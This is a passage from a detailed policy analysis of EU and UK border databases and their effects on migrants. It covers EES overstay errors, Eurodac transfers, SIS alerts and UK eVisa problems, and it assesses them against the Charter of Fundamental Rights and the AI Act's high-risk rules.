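Nobody has published the number of such errors, but even a very low rate would affect many people. The EES had registered more than 160 million entries and exits by August, according to *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (The Brussels Times, 2026). If half were exits and guards missed one departure for every 1,000 they recorded, about 80,000 departures would be missing, and each could eventually make someone look like an overstayer. A statistician could estimate that error and subtract it from the total, but the estimate wouldn't help a border guard tell whether a particular traveller's record was wrong.

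The official figures are also easy to misread. The European Commission reported in May that guards had turned away almost 7,000 travellers for having overstayed. That figure includes only people who tried to enter, so it leaves out anyone who overstayed and never came back to a border.

It doesn't show that the EES caught them either. According to eu-LISA's *EES Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026), the automatic calculator was unreliable while some crossing points were not yet using the system, and the law required authorities to disregard its results. Guards presumably relied on stamps for most of these refusals. The 4,353 refusals for used-up days in early 2026 are therefore also weaker evidence of the system's effect.

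The overstay figures due for the period after 10 April were still missing in mid-November. The latest EES statistics listed by eu-LISA covered only the first quarter. National authorities could therefore act on lists of names without the public knowing the total number of overstayers.

Governments can use the totals to manage populations, through the ETIAS risk indicators and decisions about visa exemptions. A Moldovan who has never left Moldova could then face closer checks because other Moldovans overstayed or wrongly appeared to have overstayed.

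All this takes very little technology. Maretti and Salvatori rank types of system from fixed rules up to large language models, and argue that ethical problems grow with technical complexity. The EES calculator is at the lowest level of their ranking, yet it has created a new category of named people across 29 countries.

### Statistics without names

The Central Repository for Reporting and Statistics is another part of the EU's interoperability scheme, separate from the Common Identity Repository that holds people's details. It is designed to produce anonymised reports, including ones that combine data from several databases. An official might use it to find what share of people given visas at a particular consulate later claimed asylum.

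The legal scholar Niovi Vavoula argues in Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024) that EU data protection law doesn't cover this repository's reports, because anonymised data are not personal data. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives AI components of the EU's large databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in use before August 2027. The repository could therefore remain outside both sets of rules for years.

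The second half of this argument depends on whether the repository uses AI. Vavoula calls that likely, citing doctoral research by Karaiskou. Ordinary statistical software would be outside the AI Act anyway.

The first half may be too strong. Anonymising personal records is itself an operation on personal data, and small groups are hard to anonymise. eu-LISA's figures for early 2026 include one refused traveller from Tonga and one from Jamaica. The published report protects them by giving nationality, age and sex in separate tables. A customised report that combined those details with the airport could identify the Tongan to anyone who knew about his trip, and data protection law would then apply.

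But even properly anonymous reports can affect people. If a report leads officials to distrust applicants from one city, an honest applicant there has no personal entry to inspect or correct. The distrust is based on a rate for the whole group, which may be accurate. Foucault's theory fits this case better than the theories about sorting, because an authority can act on the group before it has a file on any particular member.

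### Predicting arrivals

Forecasting tools estimate how many people will come. Marcello Carammia, Stefano Iacus and Teddy Wilkin published a model in 2022 that predicts asylum applications in EU countries up to four weeks ahead. It models each pair of origin and destination countries separately, such as Syria and Germany. For each pair, it combines official figures, such as irregular border crossings and the share of applicants who receive protection, with news reports of events in the country of origin and internet search data.

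A regression then estimates how strongly past changes in each of these were followed by changes in applications, and discards those that add little. The model repeats this on a moving window of recent data, so a factor's weight can change over time. This is a fairly simple kind of machine learning.

Accuracy figures for such models mean little unless they are compared with a simple guess. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 applications next week and 900 arrive, an error of 11 per cent. If 920 people applied this week, repeating this week's number would have been wrong by only 2 per cent. The EU's asylum agency doesn't appear to publish a running comparison of its forecasts with later applications, so outsiders can't tell how often its model is more accurate than that guess. Asylum offices most need a warning when a war suddenly breaks out, but a model that learns from recent patterns will probably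 be least accurate then.

Governments can also make an accurate forecast look wrong by acting on it. If a model predicts 10,000 arrivals by sea and the EU responds by getting Tunisia to stop more boats, only 6,000 people might arrive. The forecast would then be 4,000 too high, but it may have been right about how many people would have come without the extra interceptions.

How officials use a forecast therefore matters at least as much as its accuracy. Vavoula notes that they could use it to prepare enough reception places, or to prevent people from arriving, through pushbacks or deals with neighbouring countries. The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to treat migration forecasting as high-risk, but the final law did not. The omission has some logic because officials don't use forecasts to decide individual cases, but a forecast that leads to more patrols off Libya could affect more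 people than a tool that helps decide individual applications.

### Would a fairer tool help?

Critics of these systems disagree about where the harm lies. One group concentrates on biased software, secret criteria and intrusions into privacy, and better rules could reduce all of these. Vavoula accepts that AI could make decisions more neutral and consistent, though she would ban emotion recognition altogether. oiip assumes that borders will be digital and asks what safeguards, transparency and redress people will have.

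The Bot Populi essay mapping 92 studies argues that this approach turns a political problem into a technical one. On privacy, it argues that the serious harm comes from how officials classify people once they have the data. On secrecy, it notes that consular officers were rejecting applicants for vague reasons long before they had software. On errors, it argues that institutions built on suspicion will treat almost any detail, even a misspelled name, as a contradiction. It concludes that more accurate systems would still be used to treat people as suspects.

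Metcalfe and Dencik made a similar case in 2019. They want people to ask whose interests the data serve, and reject the idea that injustice at the border is an error engineers can fix with better data. They also criticise a split among campaigners, in which digital rights groups have worked on privacy and encryption while groups that fight inequality and racism have had much less to do with technology.

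The argument rests largely on the history of visa policy. According to Bot Populi, imperial powers moved colonial subjects wherever they needed labour, then restricted their movement from the 1950s while favouring settler families. Laws stopped mentioning race openly and referred instead to "family ties" and "economic utility". In the 1990s the EU built its common visa list by adding together member states' existing restrictions. Moroccans who were used to travelling back and forth to Spain could no longer do so freely.

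This explains a lot about who needs a visa, but the list matches racial hierarchies less neatly than the essay suggests. Brazilians, Malaysians and Japanese people can visit without a visa, while Russians and Belarusians can't. The EES refusals don't fit neatly either. In the first quarter of 2026, the eight nationalities guards refused most often were Ukrainians, Albanians, Moldovans, Bosnians, Serbians, Colombians, Georgians and Kosovans. They received 13,402 refusals, two-thirds of the total, and none of them needed a visa for a short stay.

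National wealth seems to explain that pattern better than race. But the figures can't rule out racial discrimination, because consulates stop many people from Africa and Asia before they reach a border guard.

Which side is right depends partly on the case. Moyes would have had no problem if the system had recorded her exit correctly. But accuracy may make things worse for the Sudanese man in Sicily, because if he moves on to Germany, a correct match in Eurodac allows the authorities to send him back to Italy. A lower error rate won't satisfy someone who thinks that rule is unjust.

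A change in the law can also do more for people's freedom to travel than any improvement in software. The visa exemption for Kosovans, for example, lets them travel to the border without first having to get a visa from a consulate. They are still screened when they arrive, and guards refused Kosovans entry 705 times in early 2026.

Critics who reject reform are less clear about what should replace the tools. Metcalfe and Dencik want affected people to have more control over data collection, including the option to refuse it. If governments kept the visa rules but gave up the databases, officers would have to rely more on paper documents and their own hunches, which could be just as unfair.

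### Objections to the theories

International law lets states control who enters, within limits such as the ban on returning refugees to persecution. Any entry rule sorts people, even one most critics would accept, such as a ban on convicted war criminals. A critic who shows that a database sorts people must therefore also explain why its categories are unjust, for instance because they depend on where people were born rather than on what they have done.

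Individual files can also protect people from judgements about their group. If a Georgian's file shows ten visits, all ending on time, it is better evidence of her reliability than smudged passport stamps. In principle, officials could give her history more weight than Georgia's overstay rate. But the ETIAS risk indicators do not count earlier trips in a traveller's favour, so the law relies on the group comparison more than it needs to.

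Some of the theoretical language exaggerates what the systems can do. Metcalfe and Dencik describe borders that become "omnipresent" and, for some people, more impenetrable than ever. Yet, as Macdonald reported, crowds led authorities to switch the EES off. Maretti and Salvatori acknowledge this weakness, citing scholars who stress how often such systems fail and how migrants resist them. A failing system can still do harm, as the missing exits show, but these failures make a law or a contract poor evidence of what happens at the border.

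A more basic problem is that some of the theories fit any result. If ETIAS refuses many people, the refusals count as exclusion. If it approves 97 per cent, it counts as teaching travellers to accept surveillance. If it breaks down, the failure counts as a justification for a bigger budget, and if migrants evade it, the theory already allows for resistance. Each interpretation could be true, but a theory that fits every outcome cannot predict which one will occur.

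Repeated citation can also make a theoretical claim look like a finding. Metcalfe and Dencik's analysis of European databases is conceptual and doesn't measure rejection rates, but Maretti and Salvatori cite it as documenting systems that raise those rates by treating traumatised people's accounts as incoherent.

Several of the claims could still be tested:

| Claim | What would count against it | Evidence in December 2026 |
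|---|---|---|
| Authorities sort by nationality more than by conduct | People with the same travel history get the same treatment whatever their passport | eu-LISA publishes refusals by nationality, but not the number of travellers |
| The overstayer category is partly a product of bad records | Checks of a random sample find that nearly everyone listed really overstayed | Dozens of reported errors, but no such check |
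| Governments use overstay rates to steer whole nationalities | Visa and screening rules stay the same when the rates change | eu-LISA has not yet published the rates |
| Forecasts lead to interception | High forecasts are followed by more reception places and no extra patrols | No public record links forecasts to decisions |
| Migrants adapt to biometric checks | Identity fraud falls and no other method of entry increases | Fieldwork describes the methods but can't show how common they are |

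The second test would be the easiest to run. Officials could draw a few thousand names from the overstayer lists and check each person for boarding records, passport stamps or later activity in their home country. The claim that the whole regime is unjust cannot be tested this way. Statistics can show whom the regime excludes, but not whether European governments owe a Sudanese farmer the same chance of entry as a tourist from Chicago.

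## Do these systems change people's life chances?

The sociologist Max Weber used the term "life chances" for people's opportunities to obtain goods, decent living conditions and the experiences they want. He argued that members of a class have similar life chances because they bring similar property and skills to the market. Passports and immigration records might similarly raise or lower migrants' chances of reaching safety, finding work, living with their families and travelling. Because life chances are probabilities, a system that ruins one person's trip changes them only if it makes that outcome more likely for people in the same position.

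Metcalfe and Dencik ask whether data systems improve or damage the life chances of people whom society has long marginalised. The argument that border databases damage them has four premises:

1. A record in a database affects a decision about a person.
2. The decision affects that person's movement, protection, work or family life.
3. These effects fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
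4. They last, because authorities keep the records and share them.

The first two were true of a cash card that the UN refugee agency gave to asylum seekers in Greece. Metcalfe and Dencik explain that people who had arrived through the Aegean islands usually had to stay there while officials examined their claims. If someone left anyway and tried to use the card on the mainland, the system automatically suspended it. Greek policy restricted their movement, but the card meant that anyone who broke the rule lost the money they lived on.

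### Fingerprints and transfers

If the Sudanese man whom officers registered in Sicily applies for asylum again in Germany, his fingerprints will link him to Italy. Such matches are common. In 2025, countries sent Eurodac 686,054 sets of fingerprints from asylum applicants, according to eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*. The searches produced 210,471 matches with earlier applications in another country and 67,478 with irregular crossings recorded by another country. One person can account for several matches.

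Most requests for another country to take responsibility for an asylum applicant do not lead to a transfer. EUAA's *Section 6. Responsibility for an application for international protection* counts 120,000 decisions on such requests in 2025, but only about 18,000 transfers. Countries accepted about two-thirds of requests in 2024, according to Eurostat's *Statistics on countries responsible for asylum applications (Dublin Regulation)* (2025). If they accepted the same share in 2025, fewer than one in four accepted requests led to a transfer.

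At the end of 2022, Italy suspended incoming transfers, except for unaccompanied minors and people joining their families. It still accepted 85 per cent of the requests it received in 2024, but EUAA reports that transfers to Italy fell to a record low in 2025. Greece accepted only 1.8 per cent of requests in 2024. Under the rules in force until June 2026, the sending country normally had six months to carry out a transfer, or up to 18 if the applicant disappeared. If it missed the deadline, it had to examine the claim itself.

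For someone in the Sudanese man's position in 2025, the most likely effect of a match was therefore months of waiting in Germany before anyone considered why they had fled. That delay does real harm, but much less than removal to Italy would. The new Eurodac keeps records of irregular crossings for five years instead of 18 months, so matches will probably become more common. Any rise in transfers will depend largely on whether countries such as Italy take people back.

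Some transfers help the applicant, such as those made for family reasons. In 2024, family reasons accounted for about 2,100, or 3.6 per cent, of the requests that EU countries received to take charge of a new applicant.

The asylum seekers in Metcalfe's fieldwork who tried to limit their fingerprint records clearly thought the records mattered. Avoiding registration became much harder in late 2015. Greek officials fingerprinted 8 per cent of new arrivals in September 2015 and 78 per cent in January 2016, according to figures cited by Metcalfe and Dencik.

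How many people still resist is difficult to estimate. Eurodac rejected 27,481 sets of fingerprints, about 3 per cent, in 2025 because of poor quality. Some of these may have come from people who damaged their fingertips on purpose, but others will have come from labourers with worn skin or been taken by officers in a hurry. People who avoid the authorities altogether don't appear in the figures.

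### Entry bans and visa refusals

SIS, the database of alerts, provides the best evidence that sharing a record enlarges its effect, because one government's decision can then affect a person in other countries. At the end of 2025, it held 668,853 alerts for refusing someone entry or stay, according to eu-LISA's *2025 SIS Annual Statistics* (2026). During the year, officials reported 60,227 hits, or cases in which they identified someone under such an alert from another country.

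Some hits do not lead to a refusal at the border. EU countries refused entry to 132,600 people in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Non-EU entry refusals rise as EU illegal stays see sharp decline*. An alert was the reason in 13.3 per cent of cases, according to The Connexion's *France refused entry to 200 Britons and 190 Americans in 2025*. That is about 17,600 people. The other hits presumably came from police checks, visa applications and similar encounters.

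Consulates turn away far more people than border guards do. HelloSafe's *2025 Schengen Visa Refusal Barometer*, a commercial analysis of official data, reports 11.7 million applications for short-stay visas in 2024 and a refusal rate of 14.8 per cent. That is about 1.7 million refusals, roughly 14 times the number at the border that year.

The Schengen visa refusal rate ranged from under 5 per cent in East Asia to more than 35 per cent in parts of North Africa. In Türkiye it was 14.6 per cent in 2025, according to FTN News' *Turkey Schengen Visa Refusals Reach 14.6% as Greece Leads Approvals*. Consulates in South Africa received 195,946 applications that year and granted nearly 183,800 visas, according to Travel News' *SA Schengen visa demand rises*, so about 94 per cent of applications seem to have succeeded.

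These gaps support the claim that border controls affect some groups much more than others, but they are weak evidence about the effects of software. Consular officers make the decisions, and the EU's planned profiling of visa applicants has not started. The official figures are also grouped by the country where people applied, which may not be their country of nationality. South African applicants may simply have more money and steadier jobs than Algerian applicants. To measure unequal treatment, a researcher would have to compare applicants with similar incomes, jobs and travel histories, and even that would miss people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

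### Digital status in Britain

In the EU systems, a record usually helps an official make a decision, but in the United Kingdom a migrant's online record has itself become the proof of their right to live there. Nearly all migrants have needed an eVisa, a digital record of their immigration status, since June 2025, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026). To start a job or rent a flat, they use a government website to generate a nine-character "share code", with which the employer or landlord checks their status. Each code is valid for 90 days.

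The Home Office corrected 64,778 errors in eVisas between September 2025 and May 2026, according to *eVisa Problems* (2026), a report by the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain. A Home Office spokesperson told The Independent that the department had issued over 10 million eVisas and that the vast majority of holders used them without problems. If each correction concerned a different person, about one holder in 150 had an error corrected in those nine months. The real error rate could be higher, because the count covers only mistakes that people reported through an online form and the Home Office then fixed.

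Some mistakes involve mixing up different people. In a submission to the borders inspectorate, the3million (2025) described records in which the Home Office's database had merged two or more people into one identity. In August 2026 the Guardian reported that a woman had been stranded in Spain after the system mistook her for her twin sister.

The3million also collects reports from eVisa holders. One person who had worked legally in Britain for 23 years couldn't generate a share code and so couldn't start a new job. Another, whose eVisa wrongly appeared to have expired, was about to be dismissed. Between April and June 2026, 26 people reported trouble proving to an airline or other carrier that they could travel, and seven were refused boarding or missed their planned trip.

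These reports come from people who have had a problem, so they can't show how common such problems are. There are also few of them. The group had received 917 between April 2024 and the publication of Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* in 2026. But the reports do show how someone can lose a job because of an error, without any official deciding against them. Employers risk a fine if they hire someone who has no right to work, so a cautious one may choose another candidate rather than wait for a correction. The Home Office aims to fix most problems within five working days and complex ones within 15, which is too slow to help someone about to board a flight.

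There is less evidence about housing, partly because a landlord who chooses another tenant needn't say why.

Studies that go beyond complaints give a mixed picture. EIN summarises interview research that found "predominantly negative impacts", though these varied between people. Participants described technical faults, mixed-up data and repeated trouble generating share codes. The Independent reports that other migrants told researchers they liked the change to eVisas, and one said it made "the whole thing easier". The Home Office's *Experiences of migrants and employers using eVisa (2022)* (2025) surveyed 902 people with eVisas and 287 visa holders without them. It can't show how the present system works, because the fieldwork took place in June 2022, long before most migrants had to rely on an eVisa. The people with eVisas had also all proved their identity with a phone app, so they were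 probably more comfortable with technology than many who must use the system now.

SWP argues that people who lack digital skills or access to such systems are at a disadvantage whatever their legal status. One person told the3million that linking a visitor visa to an online account for their elderly, visually impaired father had been nearly impossible. His application had succeeded, but his child still couldn't access the visa.

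### What people know and fear

People can't easily protect themselves from errors in records they don't understand. According to FRA, authorities have difficulty explaining clearly how they use the data of visa applicants, asylum seekers and irregular migrants. These people often don't receive all the information, and struggle to understand what they do receive, especially when one database serves several purposes. FRA expects linking the databases to make this harder.

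FRA also interviewed border and visa officials for its report *Under watchful eyes* (2018) and found that about half of them mentioned data entry mistakes. This doesn't mean that half the records contain mistakes, since an official who sees one error a year could give the same answer as one who sees ten a day.

Fear can affect people before any official has made a decision. One visitor who had trouble linking a visa to an account told the3million that they were reconsidering their trip to Britain in case the airline couldn't find the visa. Migration Observatory's *Migrants experiences of the UK immigration system* reports that non-UK citizens who had had problems proving their rights were less confident that they could do so in future. The problems may have caused this lower confidence, but people with complicated cases may be more likely to have problems and to expect them.

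Police searches of Eurodac seem less worrying, at least for now. National police forces made 362 searches in 2025 and Europol made 741, together about 0.1 per cent of the fingerprint sets sent to the database.

### Who benefits

Database records can also improve people's chances. At the end of 2025, SIS held 137,594 alerts on missing people and on vulnerable people at risk, and officials reported 14,303 hits on such alerts from other countries that year. Politis' *Schengen System Helps Locate Missing Children and Arrest Wanted Suspects* describes the case of an Italian father who reported in December 2011 that the mother had abducted their infant. Hungarian police found the mother and child in June 2025, after years of cooperation, with the help of SIS alerts.

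A hit does not always mean that the police have rescued someone, and the same person can be found more than once. eu-LISA's figures also don't separate trafficking victims from other vulnerable people, so they can't be used to count the trafficking victims the system has helped to find. Still, a missing child could easily cross a border that has no routine checks, and a shared alert gives police on the other side an obvious way to recognise her.

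Eurodac may also help to trace migrant children, a benefit FRA identifies according to Biometric Update's *EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reports on risks of biometric IT systems*. It has recorded children under 14 only since June 2026, so it is too early to know how often it helps to trace them.

FRA also credits biometric systems with helping to combat identity theft. If a thief presents someone else's passport, a fingerprint check may expose him before he overstays or receives an entry ban in the owner's name. A traveller who has lost her papers may be able to show who she is from an existing record. FRA says this can help prevent officials from unlawfully refusing people entry.

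Other records help people prove that they obeyed the rules. In 2025, countries confirmed through SIS that 20,392 people under an order to return had left, and only 1,480 of them were subject to removal. The EES should likewise let visitors prove that they left on time, although Jojo Moyes's missing exit record had the opposite effect. Travellers who can use a working e-gate probably save time, but the queues of 2026 make it hard to count faster crossings among the benefits of the EES so far.

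### How much does the technology add?

Visa lists and asylum law would sort people even if officials used only paper. The effects described above therefore have to be divided into those of the rule itself, those of stricter enforcement and those of errors:

| Person | Effect of the rule | Effect of stricter enforcement | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum seeker in Germany | Italy may be responsible for his claim | Fingerprints reveal an earlier registration that he could have hidden | A false match sends his case to the wrong country |
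| Short-stay visitor | She must leave after 90 days | The EES counts days that a busy guard might have missed | A missing exit makes her look like an overstayer |
| Person with an entry ban | Guards must normally refuse her | Fingerprints identify her under a new name | An alert meant for someone else stops her |
| Migrant worker in Britain | Her employer must check her status | Online checks leave less room for forged papers | Her valid status appears to have expired |

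Only the last two columns measure what the technology adds. Critics and defenders can agree that the errors are harmful, but they will disagree about enforcement, because someone who thinks the rule is fair will see stricter enforcement as a benefit, even when it makes the person concerned worse off.

The effects of the databases can't always be separated from those of the rules, because some rules would hardly work without the databases. In about 70 per cent of the requests that EU countries sent each other in 2024, one country asked another to take back someone who had already applied for asylum there. Without shared fingerprints, officials would often have had to rely on the applicant to tell them about the earlier claim. Governments might not keep these rules if they couldn't enforce them.

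Daily fingerprint checks against SIS have risen from about 17,000 to 87,000 since the EES started, according to the European Commission (2026). This should make it harder to evade an entry ban by changing names. But alerts accounted for 13.5 per cent of the refusals recorded in the EES in early 2026, almost the same share as at EU borders in 2025, when most guards were still stamping passports. The extra checks may have caught more people without changing that share, if refusals on other grounds also rose.

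Overstaying accounted for 25 per cent of the refusals entered in the EES in late 2025, compared with 16.9 per cent of refusals at EU borders over the whole year. The difference probably reflects which border posts were using the system, rather than the system catching more people. Poland entered 1,443 of the 2,052 refusals for overstaying, and in all the other countries together, overstaying accounted for only 11 per cent of the refusals entered (eu-LISA, 2026).

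### What a sound study would need

To measure a system's effect on people's lives, researchers need to compare what happened to people who encountered it with what happened to similar people who did not. The statistics, surveys and interviews above describe people who encountered a system or complained about it, but none includes such a comparison group.

Some border posts started using the EES months before others, so researchers could estimate its effect by comparing how refusals changed at early and late posts for travellers of the same nationality. They would need the number of travellers as well as the number of refusals. They would also have to account for how governments chose which posts went first, since the choice probably wasn't random.

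Failures of the British eVisa website could provide an even better test, because they affect whoever happens to need a share code that week, whatever their job or nationality. The Home Office could compare these people with those who needed a code the week before, and use tax records to see how many in each group started work within the next three months. A gap between the groups would be strong evidence that the failure had kept people from getting jobs.

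FRA could study travellers' experiences in a similar way. It interviewed more than a thousand people at seven border crossing points in 2015, during trials for the smart borders plan, according to Biometric Update's *EU agency to release research on fundamental rights concerns regarding biometrics*. Asking the same questions at the same places again could show how attitudes have changed now that the checks are compulsory, although the travellers may have changed too.

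Researchers could also compare the effect of a visa rule with the effect of a database. Kosovans stopped needing short-stay visas in January 2024, almost two years before the EES started. Researchers could survey how many Kosovans visited relatives in the Schengen area before 2024, during 2024 and after the EES was fully running. The results would give a rough idea of which change mattered more to them.

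## What do EU fundamental rights and the AI Act demand of these systems?

A border system can break EU law even if nobody can show that it has changed anyone's life. Judges decide whether the authorities had a good enough reason to interfere with the rights of the person affected. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is closer to product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others, including several at the border, but most of those conditions will not apply until December 2027 or later.

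### The rights at stake

The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's own bodies, such as Frontex and eu-LISA, and national authorities when they apply EU law. Border systems mainly affect five of its rights:

| Right | Article | How a border system can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for private life | 7 | The EES keeps a log of a visitor's journeys |
| Protection of personal data | 8 | Police search fingerprints that officials took for an asylum claim |
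| Asylum | 18 | A false Eurodac match delays a claim or sends it to the wrong country |
| Non-discrimination | 21 | A screening rule mostly picks out one ethnic group |
| Effective remedy and fair trial | 47 | A traveller cannot find out why the software flagged her |

Foreigners have these rights too, but Article 21 gives them less protection than EU citizens. It forbids discrimination by sex, race, ethnic origin or religion, among other grounds. It also forbids discrimination by nationality, but the Court of Justice has interpreted that rule as protecting EU citizens in other member states. The EU can therefore require visas from Moroccans and not from Brazilians. A lawyer who wants to challenge a risk indicator based on nationality has to argue that it is a proxy for another forbidden ground, such as ethnic origin.

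Under Article 52 of the Charter, authorities may limit a right if they meet four conditions:

1. **Basis in law.** A law must authorise the limit and define its scope clearly.
2. **Essence.** The limit must leave the core of the right intact. A law that gave people no way at all to challenge a decision would fail here.
3. **Necessity.** The limit must serve a recognised public aim that a less intrusive measure could not achieve as well.
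4. **Proportionality.** The benefit must justify the harm to people's rights.

Some rights allow no such balancing. No government may send a man back to Sudan if he faces a real risk of torture there, however good its reasons.

Lawmakers sometimes write this reasoning into a law, though the Court can still disagree with them. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council banned AI tools that make fake intimate images of real people, and the preamble to their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains why the ban is a justified limit on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

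### Testing the storage of visitors' biometrics

The EES keeps every short-stay visitor's facial image, and most visa-exempt visitors' fingerprints, for three years after the last exit.

The 2017 EES law provides a clear enough legal basis, since it lists the data, the purposes, the retention periods and the authorities with access. The system probably also respects the essence of the right to privacy, because a visitor's file reveals little beyond her border crossings. The Court found that the use of airline booking data, which can reveal more, respects that essence.

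Necessity is harder to establish, but defenders can cite two judgments. In 2013 the Court upheld the rule that EU passports must contain fingerprints. The Court accepted the method's errors because it still made fraud much less likely. In 2019 the Court upheld a central Dutch register of the fingerprints and faces of foreigners who had applied for residence permits, which could keep the data for five years after they left. The main justification was preventing identity fraud, which is also one of the main aims of the EES. A less intrusive method would not work as well. A kiosk could compare a visitor's face with her passport chip and then delete the image, but it would not detect that she had come a month earlier on another passport.

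Critics can reply that the 2013 case concerned fingerprints stored in the holder's own passport, not in a central database that police can search. They can also cite the Court's 2017 objection to a draft agreement on sending booking data to Canada. Canada would have kept all air passengers' data after they left the country, but the Court saw no link between the fight against terrorism and departed passengers who had raised no suspicion.

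The retention period looks like the weak point. The software needs only the last 180 days of records to apply the 90-day rule, but the EES keeps files for about six times as long. Other rules already cover many of the people authorities worry about, since overstayers' files last five years and people under an entry ban have alerts in SIS. The extra two and a half years would mainly help catch people who left on time and came back much later under a new name. For most visitors, the benefit is not having to register again. The EU could offer longer storage to those who want it and delete everyone else's biometrics after 180 days.

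The Dutch judgment suggests that the Court would probably accept storing the data for three years to prevent fraud. It is less clear that the Court would accept police access to data on people whom nobody suspects, even though the law limits this access to cases of terrorism and serious crime. The Court does not appear to have ruled on either point.

### Which tools are AI in the legal sense?

The AI Act applies only to software that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that many automated decision systems therefore fall outside the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court can settle what the Act means.

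In migration, asylum and border control, the Act lists four uses of AI as high-risk:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessing the risk that a person poses, such as a security, health or irregular migration risk
- helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence, including the evidence
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when checking travel documents

A high-risk tool is legal if its provider and user meet the Act's conditions and no other law forbids it. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label simply by having a human make the final decision. Governments usually defend these tools by saying that a human makes the final decision.

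The draft guidelines include examples that resemble many of the tools already in use. Applied to those tools, they give roughly this result:

| Tool | AI in the Act's sense? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| EES day count, passport-number lookup in SIS | No | Outside the Act |
| Comparison of a face with the passport chip at an e-gate | Yes | Not high-risk |
| Search for a traveller's face in a database | Yes | High-risk |
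| ETIAS screening rules | Unclear | High-risk if AI plays a part in flagging people, otherwise outside the Act |
| Dialect recognition in asylum cases | Yes | High-risk |
| Analysis of an asylum seeker's phone | Depends on the software | High-risk if AI tests the applicant's story, exempt if it only extracts all the location data |
| Neutral summaries of asylum interviews | Yes | Exempt if the provider documents why |
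| Towers and drones that detect people and alert patrols | Yes, if they use trained image recognition | High-risk |
| Camp cameras that track people and alert staff | Yes, if they use trained image recognition | High-risk |
| Forecasts of arrivals | Usually | Not high-risk |

The AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom, so the table's entry on interview summaries assumes an EU country that copied the British tool. British authorities must still follow UK data protection and equality law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

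If Frontex is right that the ETIAS screening rules involve no AI, and people choose the risk indicators using ordinary statistics, the Act will not apply to the rules, even though they will be used to profile millions of travellers. The draft guidelines do close one loophole. If AI calculates overstay rates by route and season, and a simple program uses those rates to flag named travellers, the two together count as one high-risk system.

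Other boundaries of the high-risk category look easier to exploit. Software that detects that a car took unusually long to reach the border is high-risk if it flags the driver as a migration risk, but not if it only selects the car for a technical inspection, even if guards routinely check the passengers as well.

Whether software used at sea is high-risk depends mainly on the provider's stated purpose. Software used only for rescue is not high-risk, but software used for both rescue and border control can be. Frontex therefore could not avoid the rules just by pointing out that its flights also save lives. It is less clear whether the rules cover software that detects boats, since the draft refers to detecting people.

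### What the Act bans and what it leaves out

The AI Act's general bans apply at the border, including those on some forms of social scoring and on using only a profile to predict that someone will commit a crime. The Act has no ban specific to migration.

The AI Act restricts emotion recognition less at the border than at work. An employer may not use it on staff, except for medical or safety reasons, but a border guard may use it on a traveller if other laws permit. In her Verfassungsblog article, Vavoula calls for a complete ban, arguing that emotions vary between cultures and that facial expressions do not reliably show what someone feels. In its draft, the Commission acknowledges documented risks of inaccuracy and bias in lie detectors, but treats these as reasons to regulate them. Careful documentation seems unlikely to help if a tool doesn't work.

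The police may use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent an attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in serious cases. According to the European Commission, passport control is not a public place, so this restriction does not apply there. It does apply in the public parts of an airport, in the street leading to a crossing point and normally in a nearby forest.

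Vavoula worries that authorities will stretch the exceptions, since people in an unseaworthy boat are always in danger and some may be trafficking victims. Requiring approval by a judge or an independent authority should limit this, but she notes that it is unclear which authorities will qualify.

The AI Act does not classify biometric verification as high-risk, because lawmakers thought it would affect people's rights much less than scanning people in crowds without their involvement. That is reasonable at a staffed border post, where an officer can take over if the gate rejects someone. It is less convincing for people whose faces or fingerprints repeatedly fail to match, and Vavoula points out that verification can also be discriminatory. Forecasts of arrivals are not high-risk either, unless someone applies them to identifiable people.

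### What providers and authorities must do

The provider, usually the developer, must assess the risks of a high-risk tool, use suitable training and test data, and document how the tool works. The provider must also show that the tool is accurate and secure, keeps logs, and allows effective human oversight.

The authority that uses the tool must follow the instructions, assign trained staff and monitor the results. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk tool to help make a decision about them. Before first using such a tool, a public authority must assess how the tool could affect fundamental rights.

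The 2026 amendment lets authorities reuse parts of their data protection assessments for this purpose. This avoids duplicate work only if the original assessment is sound. The Greek migration ministry's assessments of its camp surveillance were badly incomplete.

The amendment also allows more organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in AI. They may do so only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This could help an authority find out whether an AI tool uses a city as a proxy for ethnicity, but the new permission does not oblige authorities to run such tests.

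### The exceptions

A provider can decide that its tool is not high-risk, even if the tool's use is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 6(3) allows this if the tool performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Lawmakers reasoned that such tools do not materially influence decisions. A tool that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

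Vavoula predicted in 2024 that providers would exempt most AI in this field. The European Parliament had wanted them to notify an authority when they thought a tool was not high-risk, but the final law only requires them to document their reasons, register the tool and show their assessment to authorities on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the register entry. The European Parliament and Council said this would cut costs without weakening protection. Authorities can still reclassify a tool and fine a provider that mislabelled it to avoid the rules.

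The draft guidelines make her prediction less likely for risk scoring, because software that flags a named traveller is usually profiling. They are less strict for asylum offices. A tool that only highlights word-for-word differences between two statements can be exempt, but one that labels those differences as credibility concerns is high-risk.

Exempting "neutral" interview summaries is a mistake, or at least premature, because reviewers in the British pilot had to remove faulty ones. The draft denies the exemption to tools that add things the applicant never said, but does not mention tools that leave things out. If a provider claims the exemption, the Act's duty to tell applicants about high-risk tools does not apply either.

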